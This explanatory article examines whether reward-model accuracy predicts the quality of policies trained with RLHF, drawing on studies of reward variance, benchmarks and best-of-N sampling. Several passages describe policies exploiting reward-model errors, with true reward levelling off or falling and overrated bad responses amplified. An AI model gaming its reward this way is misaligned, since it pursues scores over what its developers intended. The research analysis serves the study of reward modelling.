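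Validation loss and accuracy are not reliable guides if the validation pairs differ from the ones that matter. Nikulkov's Llama reward model trained on the Skywork data ranked 92.6% of held-out Skywork pairs correctly, but only 61.9% of the Anthropic comparisons. The order of two models can also reverse from one test set to another. On held-out Skywork pairs, the Qwen3 8B model trained with the logistic loss beat the DPO-style one by 90.3% to 83.0%, but on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, the DPO-style model led by 51.7 to 47.4.

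## Experiments on whether accuracy predicts the trained language model

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still not train the better policy that engineers expect from an accurate one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such a model can train a policy far more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong. Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are for the responses the policy itself writes, which accuracy doesn't measure.

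### Why a small spread of scores slows training

RLHF usually relies on policy gradient methods, which make each sampled response more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the average. If the scores are nearly equal, training has almost nothing to work with. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

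$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-V)^2\big], \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)].$$

The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another because the policies generate different responses.

The simplest case is a single prompt and a policy with a separate parameter $\theta_y$ for each response, so that $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. The derivative of the average score with respect to $\theta_y$ is then $\pi(y)(r(y)-V)$. Since no probability exceeds one, the squared length of the gradient satisfies

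$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-V)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)].$$

With very small steps, the average score rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so that rate is at most the reward variance. Similarly, the average true reward rises at a rate no greater than the product of the standard deviations of the scores and the true rewards. Neither limit includes the ranking of the responses. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start either, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference model.

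Razin and colleagues show that, for language models in general, training with low reward variance cannot start slowly and then speed up, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

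### Two reward models with the same ranking

Suppose the policy writes responses A and B half the time each, and almost never writes response C, which is nonsense. The true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C. The table compares three reward models whose scores all range from −1 to 1. The last column gives the training time, in arbitrary units, until the policy writes A 90% of the time, assuming very small steps and no KL penalty.

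| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Accuracy on the three pairs | Reward variance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 100% | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 100% | 0.0025 | 66 |
| Model 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 67% | 1 | 3.3 |

Models 1 and 2 rank the responses identically, but Model 2 takes ten times as long. Most of its range separates C from the other two responses, which doesn't help a policy that never writes C. Model 3 wrongly ranks C above B but is still the fastest, because it puts the largest gap between A and B.

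The theorem of Razin and colleagues covers an extreme case. Their inaccurate reward model gives one good response a high score and can rank all the others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it may correctly rank only the pairs that include the good one, which are 0.2% of all pairs. The policy still quickly learns to write the good response, provided it already did so reasonably often. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long if the spread of its rewards is small enough.

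Multiplying Model 2's scores, or the learning rate, by ten would speed up its training on a single prompt with exact gradients. With many prompts, it would also speed up training on those where the scores were already well separated. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. Razin and colleagues warn that when the variance is low, noise can dominate this estimate, and larger scores amplify the noise. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling the rewards did not change the pattern of results.

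### Testing reward variance on language models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on example responses and then trained it with different reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on data labelled by ArmoRM. Across the five, the share of prompts with responses from the policy varied from 0% to 100%, and the other prompts kept their original UltraFeedback responses. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but with much smaller gaps between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

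| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the trained reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than even training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit their errors.

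After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. For accuracy, it was −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the artificial one strongly affects them. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained models in the same order, so among those models their rank correlations with any outcome would be identical. The experiment shows that high accuracy isn't sufficient, but not that variance is the better guide among reward models that people would normally train.

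A second experiment used four publicly available reward models, with RewardBench scores between 65.4 and 90.9, and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the highest true reward depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It also produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward. High variance makes the policy change quickly, but accuracy determines whether the change increases true reward.

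### Two earlier studies

Researchers had noticed the problem before this explanation appeared. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as flawed substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimised a policy against each reward model using best-of-N sampling with 1,280 responses per prompt and, separately, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, without a KL penalty. They measured success as the gain in true reward divided by the gain from optimising the true reward directly.

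Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with success for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO (1 means the two rankings agree completely). Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, although a correlation of 0.75 would be quite useful for choosing a reward model. They have better support for their complaint that reward models with similar accuracy often produced very different policies. All 90 combinations come from the same ten models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent combinations. The paper also gives 0.48 instead of 0.61 elsewhere for what appears to be the same PPO setup. The models in the main experiment differed only in label noise, so it doesn't test differences in architecture and training data. In a further test of best-of-N sampling, the correlation was much lower when the reward models were trained on different portions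 of the data.

How well accuracy predicted the results also depended on how it was measured. The most informative test pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N sampling, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO, which pushes the policy further. For the same total number of responses, having more per prompt usually improved the prediction. Replacing the test prompts with new ones of the same kind weakened the prediction for PPO. Drawing the test responses from the policy's starting model gave no consistent benefit. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, and fell for best-of-N sampling, to 0.64.

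Wen and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which accuracy would be all one needs to know. Suppose a reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the policy then raises its average score, only part of the increase is real. The paper computes this part numerically, but it has a simple formula. For an accuracy of $a$ against the true ranking,

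$$\text{real share of the increase} = \cos^2(\pi a).$$

The real share is about 10% when accuracy is 60%, 50% when it is 75%, and 90% when it is 90%. Actual reward models did not follow this curve reliably. For some choices of true reward, the true reward kept rising under optimisation, while for others it fell with nearly all the substitutes. Independent normal noise cannot cause a fall, so some errors must have been systematic, giving high scores to certain kinds of bad response.

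Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The reward models used Longformer, a network for long texts, and scored an answer's relevance, factuality or completeness. The researchers saved reward models at different points in training, which gave accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

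The main weakness of this result is that the researchers judged the policies with three further reward models, which were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate, barely better than the best of the reward models they were testing. A policy that scored well may simply have matched these models' errors. The paper also selects the best result from many combinations of reward model and training time, so a model of middling accuracy could have come out best by chance. Finally, it measures accuracy as the share of correct yes-or-no classifications, which is not the same as preference accuracy.

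Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute the paradox to overfitting by the most accurate reward models. Reward variance could be part of the explanation, but it alone does not explain the results on all three tasks. The reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable ones for factuality.

### Choosing among samples and reinforcement learning

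The evidence for accuracy is strongest for best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters. *RM-Bench* (2024) reported that reward models with higher benchmark scores also made better choices among a 13-billion-parameter model's answers to coding and mathematics problems.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts. In most of its categories, a reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25% right. They evaluated 113 reward models, then had each choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. A high correlation is easier to reach when reward models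 range widely in quality, as these did, so the benchmark may be less useful for separating a few strong candidates.

The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 reward models. The model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint across several training settings, which may have hidden some differences.

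Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. They had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model, which descends from the same Llama base model but went through different later training. Performance also dropped, though less severely, when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks and advise engineers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of using the finished reward model. These results fit the theory that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy, but they do not show whether low reward variance caused the failures.

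Three studies from 2026 also found that accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning poorly:

| Study | What it tested | Correlation of accuracy with the trained policy's quality |
|---|---|---|
| Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | 13 reward models, each used to train four language models | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *R-Align* (2026) | Reward models that write out their reasons before judging | 0.37 |
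| *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) | Reward models that have to follow an individual user's preferences | 0.03 to 0.37, depending on the benchmark |

The last two figures call for caution. In *R-Align*, all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that it would hide even a strong relationship. Its alternative measure, which also checks the written reasons, reached a correlation of 0.95. The coefficients in *Personalized RewardBench* are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, too few to distinguish 0.37 from zero. Its correlations for best-of-N sampling were also low, between 0.09 and 0.26, so a benchmark does not necessarily predict performance even in this simpler use.

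### Which ranking errors do harm

Shang and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts so little because it counts all ranking errors equally, although they affect training differently. In the simplified policy above, training changes the parameter of response $y$ at a rate of $\pi(y)(r(y)-V)$. If two bad responses score below the policy's average reward $V$, both become less likely, and it hardly matters which of them the reward model ranks higher. Errors about responses that the policy almost never generates also have little effect at first, because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero.

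An error in the reward model can even help training. Suppose the policy produces an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training on the true reward raises the excellent response's parameter at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, and the mediocre one's at 0.3 × 1.24, or about 0.37. The mediocre response gains 26 times as fast because the policy produces it more often. The policy can then settle on it for a long time, since the reward variance becomes tiny once nearly every response is the same. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, that response's parameter falls slightly while the excellent one's rises at a rate of about 0.02. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent response is rare enough initially.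 The proof assumes exact gradients and responses that share no features, so that making one more likely does not directly help similar ones.

They used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure. The adjusted version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response still scores below the average of the policy's own responses, since training would make that response less likely anyway. To test it, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to write did not consistently help.

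### What the KL-based loss adds

In the example with responses A, B and C, Models 1 and 2 have the same accuracy but different KL-based losses. Suppose that 73% of annotators prefer A to B. Model 1 predicts exactly that, while Model 2 predicts 52%, which adds 0.09 nats to its loss on this pair. Choosing the model with the lower loss would correctly select Model 1 as the better one for training.

But the loss favours a spread that matches the annotators' probabilities, even if that spread is small. If only 52% of annotators preferred A to B, Model 2 would have the lower loss and would still train the policy slowly. In the experiments with Pythia, ArmoRM was the true reward by definition, yet its reward variance of 0.256 was lower than that of all five trained models. Perfect agreement with the annotators' probabilities would therefore not guarantee fast training. Fast training is also not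 always desirable, because a small gap between the rewards of two responses may correctly indicate that replacing one with the other would gain little.

A more serious limitation is that the loss and the accuracy are both averages over the collected pairs, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of responses that the policy writes later. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses was 76.2% accurate on such responses but 58.7% accurate on the policy's. A simple bound shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken. Let $W$ be the largest factor by which any pair is more common among the policy's responses than in the collected data. The excess loss on the policy's pairs can then be up to $W$ times as large, so

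$$\text{accuracy shortfall on the policy's pairs} \le \sqrt{2\,W \times \text{excess loss on the collected pairs}}.$$

If $W$ is 100, an excess loss that guarantees accuracy within five percentage points of the best possible on the collected pairs guarantees accuracy only within 50 points of the best possible on the policy's pairs. If the policy writes responses that could never have appeared in the data, $W$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

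This also helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N sampling better than reinforcement learning. Best-of-N sampling can make a response at most N times as likely, because the response has to appear among the N samples. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of bad response 0.1% of the time, the reward model scores it one point too high, and all other responses have equal scores. Best-of-16 sampling would return this kind of response for at most 1.6% of prompts. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. With β at 0.05, the ideal policy makes the overrated responses $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely relative to the others and writes almost nothing else. Only about 0.2% of pairs drawn from the reference model would include an overrated response, so correcting the scores could change the accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and the loss by at most 0.002 nats.

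Actual training may stop long before it reaches this ideal policy. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses have almost no effect for a limited time, but the responses must be exponentially rarer for this to hold over longer training. Short training runs and a strong KL penalty therefore protect against errors that neither measure would reveal. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's own responses as it changes addresses the cause of these errors more directly.

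Wen and colleagues measured calibration error, which is the closest these experiments come to testing the KL-based loss as a predictor. Calibration error is the average gap between the accuracy that a reward model's score differences imply and its actual accuracy. Its rank correlation with success had a magnitude of only 0.17 for best-of-N sampling and 0.06 for PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy on the same responses.

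This is weak evidence against the loss, because calibration error measures only whether the probabilities are right on average, while the loss also depends on how well the model separates easy pairs from hard ones. Calibration should not matter for best-of-N sampling, and PPO was run without a KL penalty, so there was no fixed β to make the scale of the scores matter. A direct test would train policies with many reward models at a fixed β, measure held-out loss and held-out accuracy on both collected pairs and the policy's own responses, and compare how well they predict the results.

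### Reasons to keep measuring accuracy

Accuracy is still a useful measure. It directly fits best-of-N sampling, where the correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models is the strongest result for any benchmark in these studies. It also identifies reward models that are too poor to use for reinforcement learning, as the weakest ones in the experiments of Malik and colleagues show. But it often fails to correctly rank the reward models that are good enough to use.

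Accuracy also gives some protection against exploitation of the reward model. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. Their theorem about inaccurate reward models concerns how fast the true reward first rises, and a reward model that raises it quickly at first may do worse in a longer run.

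Accuracy also has practical advantages. It needs only ranked pairs, takes far less compute than training a policy with each candidate reward model, and allows comparisons between models whose scores have different scales. Reward variance also takes little compute to estimate, since it requires only a set of responses from the starting policy and their scores, normalised to a common scale. Measuring accuracy on some of those responses before training would reveal a drop like the one from 76.2% to 58.7%.
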